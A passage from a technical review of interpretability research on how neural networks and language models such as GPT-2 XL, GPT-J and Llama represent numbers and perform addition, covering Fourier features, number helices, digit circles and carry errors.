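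The shared disc does not explain why Clock and Pizza networks behave differently. If the neurons received only the midpoint, a Clock network would have the same trouble with opposite numbers as a Pizza network. Zhong and colleagues found no such trouble in the Clock network they examined, and its distance irrelevance was five times as high as the Pizza network's. The small part of the variation outside the disc may matter, or the circles may compensate for one another. Holding the attention weights of a trained Clock network constant would test directly whether it depends on multiplication by attention.

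The pattern in the logits can't establish which mechanism a network uses either. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network without attention can do modular addition if each neuron applies ReLU to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. When the two waves have independent random shifts and there are enough neurons, the logits depend on a + b − c but not on a − b. Such a network would count as a Clock by its distance irrelevance, although it has no attention heads to multiply anything. Clock and Pizza are therefore safer as names for patterns in the logits than for internal mechanisms.

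Evidence for universality beyond modular addition is mixed. According to McCracken and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks use a generalized form of the Clock algorithm for other operations, such as combining two reorderings of a list. Stander and colleagues later found a different mechanism for combining them, based on groups of related elements. McCracken and colleagues think their theory could cover both cases, but they haven't tested the many operations in between. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the finding that each neuron uses a single frequency to other forms of modular addition. Its main example combines addition modulo 3 with addition modulo 5, which is equivalent to addition modulo 15.

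### Symmetry as an explanation

Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, argue that networks arrive at circles because addition has two symmetries. The order of the numbers doesn't matter (a + b = b + a), and neither does their grouping ((a + b) + c = a + (b + c)). They divide training into three stages, in which the network memorizes its examples, then learns to respect the symmetries, and finally arranges the numbers in a regular shape.

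To test this, they measured how much a network's predictions differ between prompts that should have the same answer. Over 20 training runs, networks reached perfect test accuracy once this difference fell below a certain level. This is weak evidence, because any network that answers everything correctly respects both symmetries. A stronger result is that penalizing violations of the symmetries during training made the networks generalize sooner, in one setting up to 100 times sooner. But the penalty also gives the network extra information. If 7 + 8 is a training prompt, the penalty effectively teaches the answer to 8 + 7.

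Hwang and Park also offer a proof that the symmetries lead to a closed helix, but it assumes that the numbers lie on a closed loop. Their three stages may depend on which part of the network they examine. They see the regular shape in the number vectors only after the network generalizes, but according to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), the weights of the last layer usually become organized before the number vectors do.

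They also dispute the role of weight decay, because one of their networks reached perfect test accuracy without it. However, that network had no attention and trained on 80% of the prompts, while Nanda and colleagues' failed attempts without weight decay used 30%, so both findings may hold in their own settings. The symmetry account gives no reason to expect Clock over Pizza or the reverse, since both treat a and b alike and give correct answers.

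### Why the task is a special case

A circle suits modular addition because the answer wraps around. With a modulus of 113, 60 + 70 is 17, so the network can treat 17 and 130 as the same number. It also doesn't need to represent that 112 is larger than 3. Ordinary addition does depend on size, which is why Kantamneni and Tegmark's number helix includes a straight line.

These networks also learn numbers only as items to be added. Their training data contains no decimal digits, prices or dates, so any set of frequencies that separates the answers works. With a modulus of 113, a wave of frequency 14 repeats about every 8.07 numbers. This period has no connection to base 10, unlike the periods of the number helix.

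Grokking also depends on training repeatedly on a small set of examples. When Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a constant supply of new five-digit sums, training and test loss fell together. Grokking appeared only when they limited the training set to 700 sums.

Even when the answer wraps around, a language model may not use the corresponding circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama handles months, weekdays and hours, including prompts such as "four hours after 18:00". The model used ordinary base-10 addition for all three, with neurons whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10 or 20 numbers.

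## Fourier features in GPT-2 XL's addition

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already found base-10 periods like Llama's in a much smaller model, GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, they first fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", using five phrasings and numbers from 0 to 260. GPT-2's tokenizer has a single token for every number up to 520, so the model could always answer with one token. After training on 27,400 examples, it answered 99.74% of the test questions correctly.

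Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to track the model's predicted answer across layers. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-scoring number was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct sum, and later layers corrected it. They take this as a sign that the model calculates its answers, since they would expect a memorized answer to appear all at once in certain layers.

### Waves across the possible answers

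The researchers next applied the logit lens to the output of each attention layer and each MLP, looking at every candidate answer from 0 to 520. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raises the logits of all the even numbers. The attention output in layer 40 gives higher logits to numbers that leave the same remainders as 108 when divided by 5 and by 10. Most MLPs also give higher logits to numbers close to 108.

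Zhou and colleagues then took a Fourier transform of each pattern across the candidates. Wave k completes k cycles over the whole range, so its period is 520/k. They called waves with k of at least 50 (a period of at most 10.4) high-frequency and the rest low-frequency. Over the last 15 layers, only a few high-frequency waves stood out, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Strong low-frequency waves appeared in the MLPs but not in attention.

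The following table shows how the fast waves combine for 15 + 93. For simplicity, all four waves have a height of 1 in the table, but their heights differ in GPT-2 XL.

| Wave | 107 | 108 | 110 | 113 | 118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 (even) | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Period 2.5 (remainder 3 by 5) | −0.81 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 1 |
| Period 5 (remainder 3 by 5) | 0.31 | 1 | −0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| Period 10 (last digit 8) | 0.81 | 1 | 0.31 | −1 | 1 |
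| Total | −0.69 | 4 | 0.81 | 0 | 4 |

Any number that ends in 8 is even and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, so the waves with periods 2, 2.5 and 5 add no information to the period-10 wave. But like the extra circles in the modular-addition networks, they help separate the answer from its neighbours. On the period-10 wave alone, 108 scores 1 and 107 scores 0.81. The period-2.5 wave peaks at the same whole numbers as the period-5 wave but scores their immediate neighbours much lower.

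The fast waves don't distinguish 108 from 98 or 118. The slow waves do, which only requires placing the answer roughly. Neighbouring numbers are hard to separate on a slow wave, because on one of period 520 they are just 0.7 degrees apart. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the period-2 wave in the outputs of the MLPs and attention layers, the model's answer was correctly odd or even 99.59% of the time. With only the period-520 wave, the model missed the exact sum more than 96% of the time, and its answers formed a bell curve around the correct one.

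### Filtering out slow or fast waves

To test whether GPT-2 XL needs these waves, the researchers filtered them out. They replaced each output vector with the nearest vector that adds nothing to the logits at the chosen frequencies. They did this for all attention layers, all MLPs, or both:

| Filtered components | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.12% | 78.36% |
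| MLPs | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

As expected, removing slow waves from the MLPs made the model miss by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 while still getting the last digit right, and removing fast waves from attention caused errors smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly determines its remainders.

Attention and the MLPs divide the work less cleanly than this summary suggests. Removing fast waves from attention lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points and removing them from the MLPs lowers it by less than 2, but removing them from both lowers it by 73. The MLPs must therefore supply a good deal of information about remainders when attention doesn't. Attention likewise seems to help with the estimate when the MLPs' slow waves are missing. In the conference version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge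 that attention also contributes to the approximation.

It is also uncertain whether attention computes the remainders or only copies them from earlier positions. The analysis follows the last token position, but the prompt has other tokens after the second number. MLPs at those positions could compute that the sum ends in 8, and an attention head could then copy the result to the last position. The filters would attribute these waves to attention in either case. Filtering shows that the waves matter for the answer, but not how the model gets from the waves for 15 and 93 to those for 108. It might add angles, as the small modular-addition networks do.

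### Training from scratch

GPT-2 XL had these waves after pre-training (its initial training on ordinary text), before it was fine-tuned. The embeddings, or vectors, that it looks up for number tokens have strong waves with the same four periods. Zhou and colleagues found similar patterns in the embeddings of other pre-trained models.

To test what pre-training contributes, the researchers trained a GPT-2 XL from random starting weights on the addition questions alone. It reached 94.44% accuracy, and its wrong answers were within 2 of the correct one. Neither its embeddings nor its later layers had prominent fast waves, so it seems to have learned only to estimate the sum, though quite accurately.

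The effect was larger in GPT-2 small. Trained from scratch, it got 53.95% of the test questions right. The researchers then gave it the number embeddings from a pre-trained model, kept them fixed, and trained the rest of the model from random weights. Accuracy rose to 100% in all five training runs, and the model learned much faster.

This is good evidence that pre-trained embeddings help, but weaker evidence that the fast waves are the reason, because these embeddings also group numbers by size and may contain other useful information. Removing only the fast waves from the embeddings before training would have separated the two explanations. A later experiment supports the role of the waves. According to *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the same group showed in 2025 that building Fourier features directly into number embeddings makes arithmetic easier to learn.

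### Models without fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues also tested two models that they had not fine-tuned, GPT-J and Phi-2 (a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters), giving them four worked examples before each question. The outputs of the attention layers and MLPs again had prominent waves with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. When the models were wrong, the error was usually a multiple of 10 (93% of the time for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2). The researchers consider this strong evidence that both models add with Fourier features, but they report no filtering experiments on either model, so the evidence shows only that the waves are present.

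Zhou and colleagues could examine only the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. All the errors of the two GPT models were multiples of 10, as were 87% of PaLM 2's. This fits a method that gets the remainders right and the size wrong, but a missed carry in digit-by-digit addition produces the same kind of error. They present the use of Fourier features in these models as a hypothesis.

GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on multiplication reached only 74.58% accuracy. The same four periods stood out as in addition, along with one of about 3.3. This suggests that the waves are a general way of representing numbers rather than something the model develops for addition.

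### Why ordinary text produces waves

Nobody designs these waves into a language model. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace such patterns to how often words occur near each other. For two words i and j, they use a measure that is approximately

log(P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)))

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding the words together and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. The measure is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Simple models such as word2vec learn one fixed vector per word, and the dot product of two vectors approximates this measure.

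If the measure depends only on the distance between two words, the pair January and March has the same value as the pair June and August. In a table of all pairs of months, each row is then the row above it shifted by one place. Any such table can be broken down into sine and cosine waves, so each month's vector consists of its coordinates on circles that the months go around once a year, twice a year, and so on.

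Karkada and colleagues also derive the strength of each wave. If the association between words falls off exponentially with distance, the wave with n turns has a height proportional to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ describes how far the association reaches. The height shrinks as n grows, so the slowest waves are the strongest. This is why the months look like a simple circle when plotted in two dimensions. A series with two ends, such as historical years or a number line, gives similar waves that form an open curve.

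The predictions matched word vectors trained on English Wikipedia and vectors inside Google's Gemma 2 2B. The tests covered months, the years from 1700 to 2020 and, in two dimensions, US states. The curve for the years had kinks around the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that those years aren't interchangeable with others.

The circle of months also still appeared when the researchers reset all the month–month values in the table to what chance would give. Many other words are seasonal, and they are enough to put the months in order. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August".

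This theory explains waves in general better than it explains the specific waves GPT-2 XL uses to add. Karkada and colleagues did not test integers in sums, and an exponential fall-off produces strong slow waves but no peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The general form of the theory could produce such peaks if, for example, 36 were more closely associated with 46 than with 43. However, it also assumes that no number is special, which is probably false of round numbers in real text.

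### Peaks and readable remainders

Fu and colleagues, who include all four researchers from the GPT-2 XL study, tested where these peaks come from. They trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text, using a tokenizer with a single token for each number from 0 to 999. Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every kind of model they trained on text. The peaks appeared even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

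A peak therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned remainders. Fu and colleagues demonstrate this by placing each number n on a line at

A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

With A = 5 and B = 0.03, all numbers below 1,000 that end in 6 lie between 30 and 33, and those that end in 7 lie between 35 and 38, so a linear classifier can easily tell them apart. With B = 31, the peak at period 10 is exactly as strong, but the number 36 lies at 123, next to 40 at 124, while 46, which also ends in 6, lies at 154. The last digits are mixed along the line, and a linear classifier does hardly better than chance.

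The researchers used such classifiers to test whether each model's embeddings reveal the last digit. They scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and repeated the test after removing different kinds of information from the training text:

| Training condition | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| Transformer, normal text | 85.4 |
| At most one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Context of only two tokens | 40.6 |
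| Numbers swapped with those from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |
| LSTM (an older kind of network), normal text | about 0 |

The peaks persisted in every row. Frequencies alone can produce them, but learning usable remainders also requires information about which words and numbers occur together, and a suitable network. Adding residual connections, the shortcuts that form a transformer's residual stream, raised the LSTM's score from chance to 39. Switching to a more common training algorithm lowered the transformer's score from 85.4 to 72.1.

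Fu and colleagues warn that earlier studies, including their own on GPT-2 XL, inferred too much from Fourier peaks. The GPT-2 XL study's main result still stands, because its filtering experiments measured the effect on the model's answers. GPT-2 XL's embeddings also pass the stricter test, with scores above 98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. So do those of seven other pre-trained models, up to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. For remainders after division by 3, GPT-2 XL's score is no better than chance, while Llama 3 8B scores 99.8.

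Training on sums alone can also produce these features, depending on the tokenizer. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on numbers of up to nine digits, using a tokenizer that split the longer numbers into groups of three digits. The last group of the answer is then the sum of the two numbers' last groups with any thousand dropped, which is addition modulo 1,000. These models developed the peaks and almost perfect scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10.

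When every number and answer fit in a single token, the scores stayed near chance and the waves varied between training runs. This helps explain why GPT-2 XL developed no prominent fast waves when Zhou and colleagues trained it from scratch on single-token numbers.

The periods also depend on the number base. Models trained on six-digit sums in base 15 learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the Fourier peaks landed at arbitrary periods and the scores stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because 10 and 15 are each the product of two different primes, so a model can split the problem into two smaller ones, whereas 16 is a power of 2 and can't be split this way.

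## The number helix in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B

Kantamneni and Tegmark tried to trace the whole process of addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, without any fine-tuning. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, one for every sum of two integers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. The models did much better with a short instruction before the sum, and all three had more trouble with larger numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark mostly analyzed GPT-J, because its MLPs have a simpler design than Llama's.

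### Fitting the helix

The researchers first ran GPT-J on the numbers 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to the residual stream after the first layer. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out, as they had in GPT-2 XL. The period-2 peak disappears when the range includes 361, but the period-2 wave also proved useful in later tests. Along the direction in which the vectors vary most, their positions changed almost linearly from 0 to 99, with a sharp break at 100. GPT-J therefore seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, and the helix describes only numbers below 100.

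Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line and the waves in one formula. They model the vector for the number a as a matrix C multiplied by nine terms:

a,
cos(360a/2), sin(360a/2),
cos(360a/5), sin(360a/5),
cos(360a/10), sin(360a/10),
cos(360a/100), sin(360a/100)

The angles are in degrees. Each column of C is the direction the vector moves when one term changes. The sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight terms have any effect. The researchers included the period of 100 because that wave is also strong and because people write numbers in base 10.

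To find C, the researchers took the vectors at the first number in the addition prompts and projected them onto the 100 directions of greatest variation. They then used linear regression to find the matrix that best predicts these reduced vectors from the nine terms, and mapped that matrix back to the model's full 4,096 dimensions.

A formula with nine terms might fit almost any set of vectors, so the fit was checked. When the numbers were shuffled before fitting, the resulting helix had no effect on the model's answers. A helix fitted on 80% of the numbers still worked on the other 20%. When a simpler helix, with only the period of 100, was fitted without any numbers ending in 3, those numbers still landed about where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95.

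### Replacing a number with its helix

The main test was activation patching. In "33 + 21 =", for example, the researchers replaced the vector at the first number with the one the formula gives for 36, and measured how much the logit for 57 rose. For comparison, they patched in the model's real vector for 36 and three other approximations of it. The first used the circles without the line, the second used the nine strongest principal components (the directions of greatest variation), and the third used a polynomial with nine powers of a. They did this for addition and five other tasks. The table shows the average rise in the correct answer's logit at the layer where each patch worked best.

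| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

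On addition problems, the helix has 86% of the real vector's effect. It does better than the principal components, even though they come from the real vector for 36 and the helix formula uses only the number itself. The polynomial does much worse, so a smooth curve that follows the number's size is not enough to reproduce the effect.

The helix does worse than the principal components in division, multiplication and the small equation, so the number vectors must contain something else that these tasks use. In division, even the polynomial does as well as the helix, perhaps because rounding down depends more on a number's size than on its last digit.

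Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether GPT-J depends on the helix to add. Removing only the helix's directions from the number's vector hurt the model's addition about as much as removing the entire vector. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses this small part of the vector to add, but it doesn't show how.

### Adding 25 and 18 on the circles

If GPT-J adds with the Clock algorithm, it adds the two angles on each circle:

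| Period | Angle of 25 | Angle of 18 | Angle of the sum | What the sum's angle means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 0° | 216° | 216° | remainder 3 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 180° | 288° | 108° | last digit 3 |
| 100 | 90° | 64.8° | 154.8° | last two digits 43 |

On the circle of period 10, the angles add up to 468 degrees, which is one full turn plus 108.

The number 143 has the same angle as 43 on all of these circles. On the largest, 75 is at 270 degrees and 68 is at 244.8. Adding these angles and subtracting a full turn gives 154.8 degrees, the same as for 25 and 18. Even a rough position on the line is enough to distinguish the two sums, because 25 and 18 add up to 43, while 75 and 68 add up to 143.

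The numbers being added are all below 100, so each has its own place on the period-100 circle. This may be why leaving out the line lowered the patching effect only from 7.21 to 6.83.

Adding numbers by their positions on a straight line alone would work badly. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), then added the positions of two numbers and took the number nearest to the result. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. They suggest that models use circles to protect against such small errors in position.

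GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with it using the helix to add. When it answers with a wrong number, the number is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Only the helix's period-100 circle and line distinguish numbers that are 10 apart.

Kantamneni and Tegmark reject missed carries as an explanation. Missed carries would also make answers 10 too low, but these errors were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. They think the problem arises when the model turns the sum into logits. GPT-J's logits rise and fall with a period of 10 across the possible answers, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct one also get higher logits. The logits also slope slightly in favour of smaller numbers, which would explain why answers are more often too low.

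### From two helices to one in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J goes through three steps once it has represented the two numbers:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the equals sign.
2. MLPs 14 to 18 use them to build the helix of the sum, with help from a few heads.
3. MLPs 19 to 27 and a few late heads use the sum's helix to raise the logit of the answer.

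Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads had 83.9% of the effect of patching them all. The researchers sorted these 20 heads by whether they affect the logits directly or through later components, and by which helices could replace their output. Eleven heads carry the two numbers, and five late ones pass the finished sum to the logits. The remaining four, in layers 15 to 18, output all three helices. Replacing each head's output with its assigned helices kept almost 80% of the effect of the 20 real outputs. Only the four heads that output all three helices could take part in the addition, so the MLPs must do most of it.

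Eleven of GPT-J's 28 MLPs account for 95% of the MLPs' total effect. From MLP 14 to MLP 18, the helix of the sum becomes an increasingly good substitute for the MLP's output, and most of the effect passes through later components. From MLP 19 on, the substitute works less well, and more of the effect reaches the logits directly. This is the evidence that MLPs 14 to 18 mainly build the sum and later MLPs mainly read it out to the logits.

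The researchers then found that GPT-J could still answer 80% of the prompts with only 1% of its neurons (4,587) working normally and the rest fixed at their averages. They modeled the input to each of these neurons as a combination of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b, where the waves have the same four periods as the helix. With these modeled inputs, GPT-J kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real ones. The inputs depend mostly on the waves in a and b before layer 19, and mostly on the waves in a + b in the later layers.

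### Does GPT-J add the angles?

These experiments reveal much more about the start and end of the calculation than about the addition itself. The helices for 25 and 18 enter MLPs 14 to 18, and a helix for 43 comes out. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, and they suspect that the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as the small modular-addition networks, but they say they could not isolate this step.

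A good fit for the helix of the sum shows that GPT-J stores the result in its usual number format, but not how it computed the result. The fit would be just as good if the model looked up 25 + 18 in a memorized table and then wrote 43 in that format. The waves in the neurons' inputs don't show how GPT-J computes the sum either. Each input is a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream, so if the stream contains helices, the inputs will contain waves whatever the neurons do next.

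GPT-J could also use the Pizza algorithm on the same circles. In that case, its period-10 signal for the sum should be weaker when the two numbers being added are on opposite sides of the circle, such as 20 and 25. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention this algorithm as a reason for caution and accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods that language models combine.

In Llama, even the evidence for the result is weaker. The helix of the first number works well, but at the equals sign the helix of the sum restores less of the answer than it does in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark tentatively attribute this to Llama's gated MLPs, which work like Qwen's and could make other methods possible, but they did not test this explanation. Other researchers had found neurons in Llama 3 8B with activity unlike anything in GPT-J. The models also differ in other ways, such as their training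 data.

### A circle for each digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) describes number vectors differently, with a separate circle for each digit. In this description, 43 is at 144 degrees on the tens circle (4 × 36) and 108 degrees on the units circle (3 × 36).

Researchers tested whether Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which has a separate token for each digit, represent numbers digit by digit. For each digit place, they trained a probe that maps a number's vector to a point on a circle, using 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000. On the other 200 numbers, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. With digits in other bases, accuracy was typically no higher than 20%, though base 5 did better. A probe that placed each number as a whole on one large circle was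 right less than 1% of the time.

The digit circles are hard to distinguish from the helix. The units circle is the same as the helix's period-10 circle. The tens circle puts all numbers from 40 to 49 at one point, while the helix's period-100 circle spreads them from 144 to 176.4 degrees. But if a probe rotates the period-100 circle back by 16.2 degrees, every number ends up within 16.2 degrees of the correct point for its tens digit. Neighbouring points are 36 degrees apart, so the nearest one is always correct, as long as there is almost no noise. A successful probe for the tens digit therefore doesn't prove that the model has a separate tens circle. If the probe were reading the period-100 circle, most of its errors should be on numbers ending in 0 or 9.

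Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses the circles. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the number's vector to the opposite side of one digit's circle in layer 3. On the tens circle, this should turn 7 into 2, so that Llama answers 325. Llama gave exactly the intended answer in 10% of trials for the tens digit and 15% for the units and the hundreds. About half the answers were at least close to the intended one. A similar edit along a straight line worked less than 1% of the time, so the circles do affect the answer. But the model must also get information about the number from elsewhere, or the edits would succeed more often.

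Llama's errors also suggest that it represents numbers by their digits. When it added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. Levy and Geva also asked it to compare pairs of numbers that differ in a single digit, and it was right for 94% of pairs when that digit was the units, 97% when it was the tens and 92% when it was the hundreds. If Llama compared positions on a number line, 121 and 122 should be much harder to tell apart than 121 and 921.

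### Months and weekdays in Llama

Neither study explains how Llama gets from two numbers to their sum. *Arithmetic in the Wild* comes closer, though its main subject is questions such as "What month is six months after August?" At the position of the word "August", Llama represents the months on a circle with a period of 12. It then treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February, rather than moving six steps around the circle.

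The researchers used distributed alignment search, the method from the Qwen study, to find small subspaces that hold the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. At the end of the prompt, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could replace the starting month or the number to add and get the expected answer more than 95% of the time. After this MLP, replacing the starting month worked far less often, but replacing the answer worked almost every time. The addition therefore seems to happen mainly in this MLP. The answer's place on the circle of months can't be read reliably until layers 22 to 25, which is too late for Llama to have added on that circle.

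Patches between different tasks are the best evidence that Llama adds ordinary numbers when it counts months. When the researchers copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. It did so about as often as it answers such questions correctly without a patch. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, Llama in over 60% of cases gave the expected number, such as 14, or that number plus 100, and it never answered with a month. It confuses 14 with 114 in the same way as 43 with 143. The researchers suggest that Llama doesn't represent the hundreds when it counts months, because the task never requires them.

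Llama's mistakes also fit this method. It answered every question about months correctly when the count stayed within the year, but only 55% when the count passed December. If Llama counted around a circle of months, passing December would make no difference. For questions it got wrong, patching its result into a sum still gave the correct total 63% of the time, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". So Llama often has the right sum but fails to convert it into a month. The study does not explain how the conversion works.

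### The 28 neurons that add

The researchers traced most of layer 18's arithmetic to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. When they set these neurons to zero, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they kept these neurons and set the rest of the MLP to zero, accuracy fell only to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers. The model uses the same neurons for calculations with months, weekdays and hours as for plain sums.

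The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and no single neuron in a group computes the answer. For "four hours after 18:00", each neuron with a period of 5 adds a vector to the residual stream. The sum of these vectors points to the position for remainder 2 on the period-5 circle, which is correct for 22. The groups for the other periods do the same on their own circles. Two neurons handle whether the sum is odd or even, and setting both to zero shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers.

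In questions about months, weekdays and hours, the two halves of the gated MLP respond to different inputs in about 17 of the 28 neurons. In neuron 8887, one half responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron multiplies the two responses. The Clock algorithm needs this kind of product, between a wave in one number and a wave in the other, so Llama may be closer to the Clock than its weak helix fit suggests. But in ordinary sums, both halves of all 28 neurons respond to both numbers, which makes the products harder to identify. The study also doesn't show that the neurons together carry out the trigonometric identities.

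Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix has no circles of period 20 or 50, so it leaves out part of these neurons' output. This could also explain part of the weaker fit.

A test with Fourier probes showed that the circles affect answers on more than one task. The researchers trained the probes only on plain sums, then used them to change the total encoded in the vector for a month question, such as from 7 to 6. Llama's answers shifted to the matching month. However, the researchers had to make the waves ten times their normal size, which they think suggests that these features alone may not fully control the answer. They don't assume that other models add in the same way.

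### Comparing the helix with other shapes

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied the three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix. They examined the vector at the equals sign in five layers of each model, for two-digit addition and multiplication. They compared six possible shapes for each of 108 quantities that could be involved in the calculation, including the two numbers, the digits of the answer and the carry.

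All 338 comparisons that clearly favoured one shape favoured either a ribbon or a torus. A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes steadily with the number, and a torus combines two circles into a doughnut shape. Kumar and colleagues regard this result as a refinement of the helix. But their plain helix had only one circle, so the result doesn't show that a ribbon fits better than the helix with four circles.

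They also tested whether each shape belongs to the quantity itself or only reflects related quantities. For example, the last digit of a sum depends on the last digits of the two numbers, so it might appear to form a circle only because those digits do. Where such related quantities were known, they removed those quantities' directions from the vectors and checked whether the evidence for the shape weakened. It weakened in 81% of 1,330 cases, including every case that involved a carry or a digit of the answer.

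Changing these shapes affected the answer's logit about as often as changing the others (42% of cases compared with 41%), so the models do not appear to ignore them. However, a circle that a probe finds for one quantity may come from another quantity.

Finally, Kumar and colleagues removed the directions that each shape occupies, and separately all the directions from which a probe can read the quantity. For addition, accuracy fell by these average amounts:

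| Model | Points lost without the shape | Points lost without all readable directions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.7 | 15.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 | 6.3 |

The averages cover many quantities and layers, including some that the models may not use, so they probably understate how much the most important shapes matter. Still, the order of the models matches Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that the helix explains the least in Llama. The test covered Llama layers 4, 8, 16, 24 and 28, so it did not directly examine layer 18, where *Arithmetic in the Wild* locates the addition.

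### Carries in longer sums

Models that write an answer one digit at a time, from left to right, need each carry before they have written the digits that produce it. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers.

A short example is 123 + 392 + 136, which equals 651. The hundreds digits add up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. Wen and colleagues define the carry potential at the hundreds as

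14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

The whole part, 1, is the correct carry, and 5 + 1 gives the 6 in 651. If the potential is 0.99, the correct carry is 0, but a small error in the model's estimate would make the model carry 1.

Qwen's mistakes follow this pattern. Most were off by one in a digit, and errors were most common when the carry potential was close to a whole number. The assumption that Qwen estimates the potential with a typical error of about 0.05 explains 80% of the variation in its error rate. In the last layer, the vectors form clusters by output digit. Vectors with the same column sum form a path from one cluster to the next as the potential rises, and many of the errors lie between clusters.

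Wen and colleagues also changed the digit Qwen wrote by pushing vectors along one of these paths. Vectors near a boundary needed a smaller push than those in the middle of a cluster. These results are weak evidence about how Qwen adds, because in the last layer any push towards the cluster for 5 will tend to raise the logit for 5. The researchers say they have not located the circuit that does the addition.

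In a more informative experiment, they used one probe to read the column sum and another to read the carry potential, and overrode Qwen's digit when it disagreed with both. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a separate version, the share was 96.0% with the true carry and the probe's column sum, but only 90.5% with the true column sum and the probe's carry. Carries therefore seem to be the main source of Qwen's mistakes.

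Much larger models also have trouble with carries. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all did poorly when adding two very long numbers. In most of their errors, the model either misaligned the two numbers or got a carry wrong where the digits in a column added up to 9 or 10. These two kinds of error made up 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude's and 92.4% of Gemini's. The carry errors resemble Qwen's, since a column sum of 9 or 10 is just below or at the point where a carry begins. But we can't tell from the errors alone whether these models estimate carries as Qwen seems to, or whether they represent numbers on a helix.

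## Arithmetic by many simple rules in Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J

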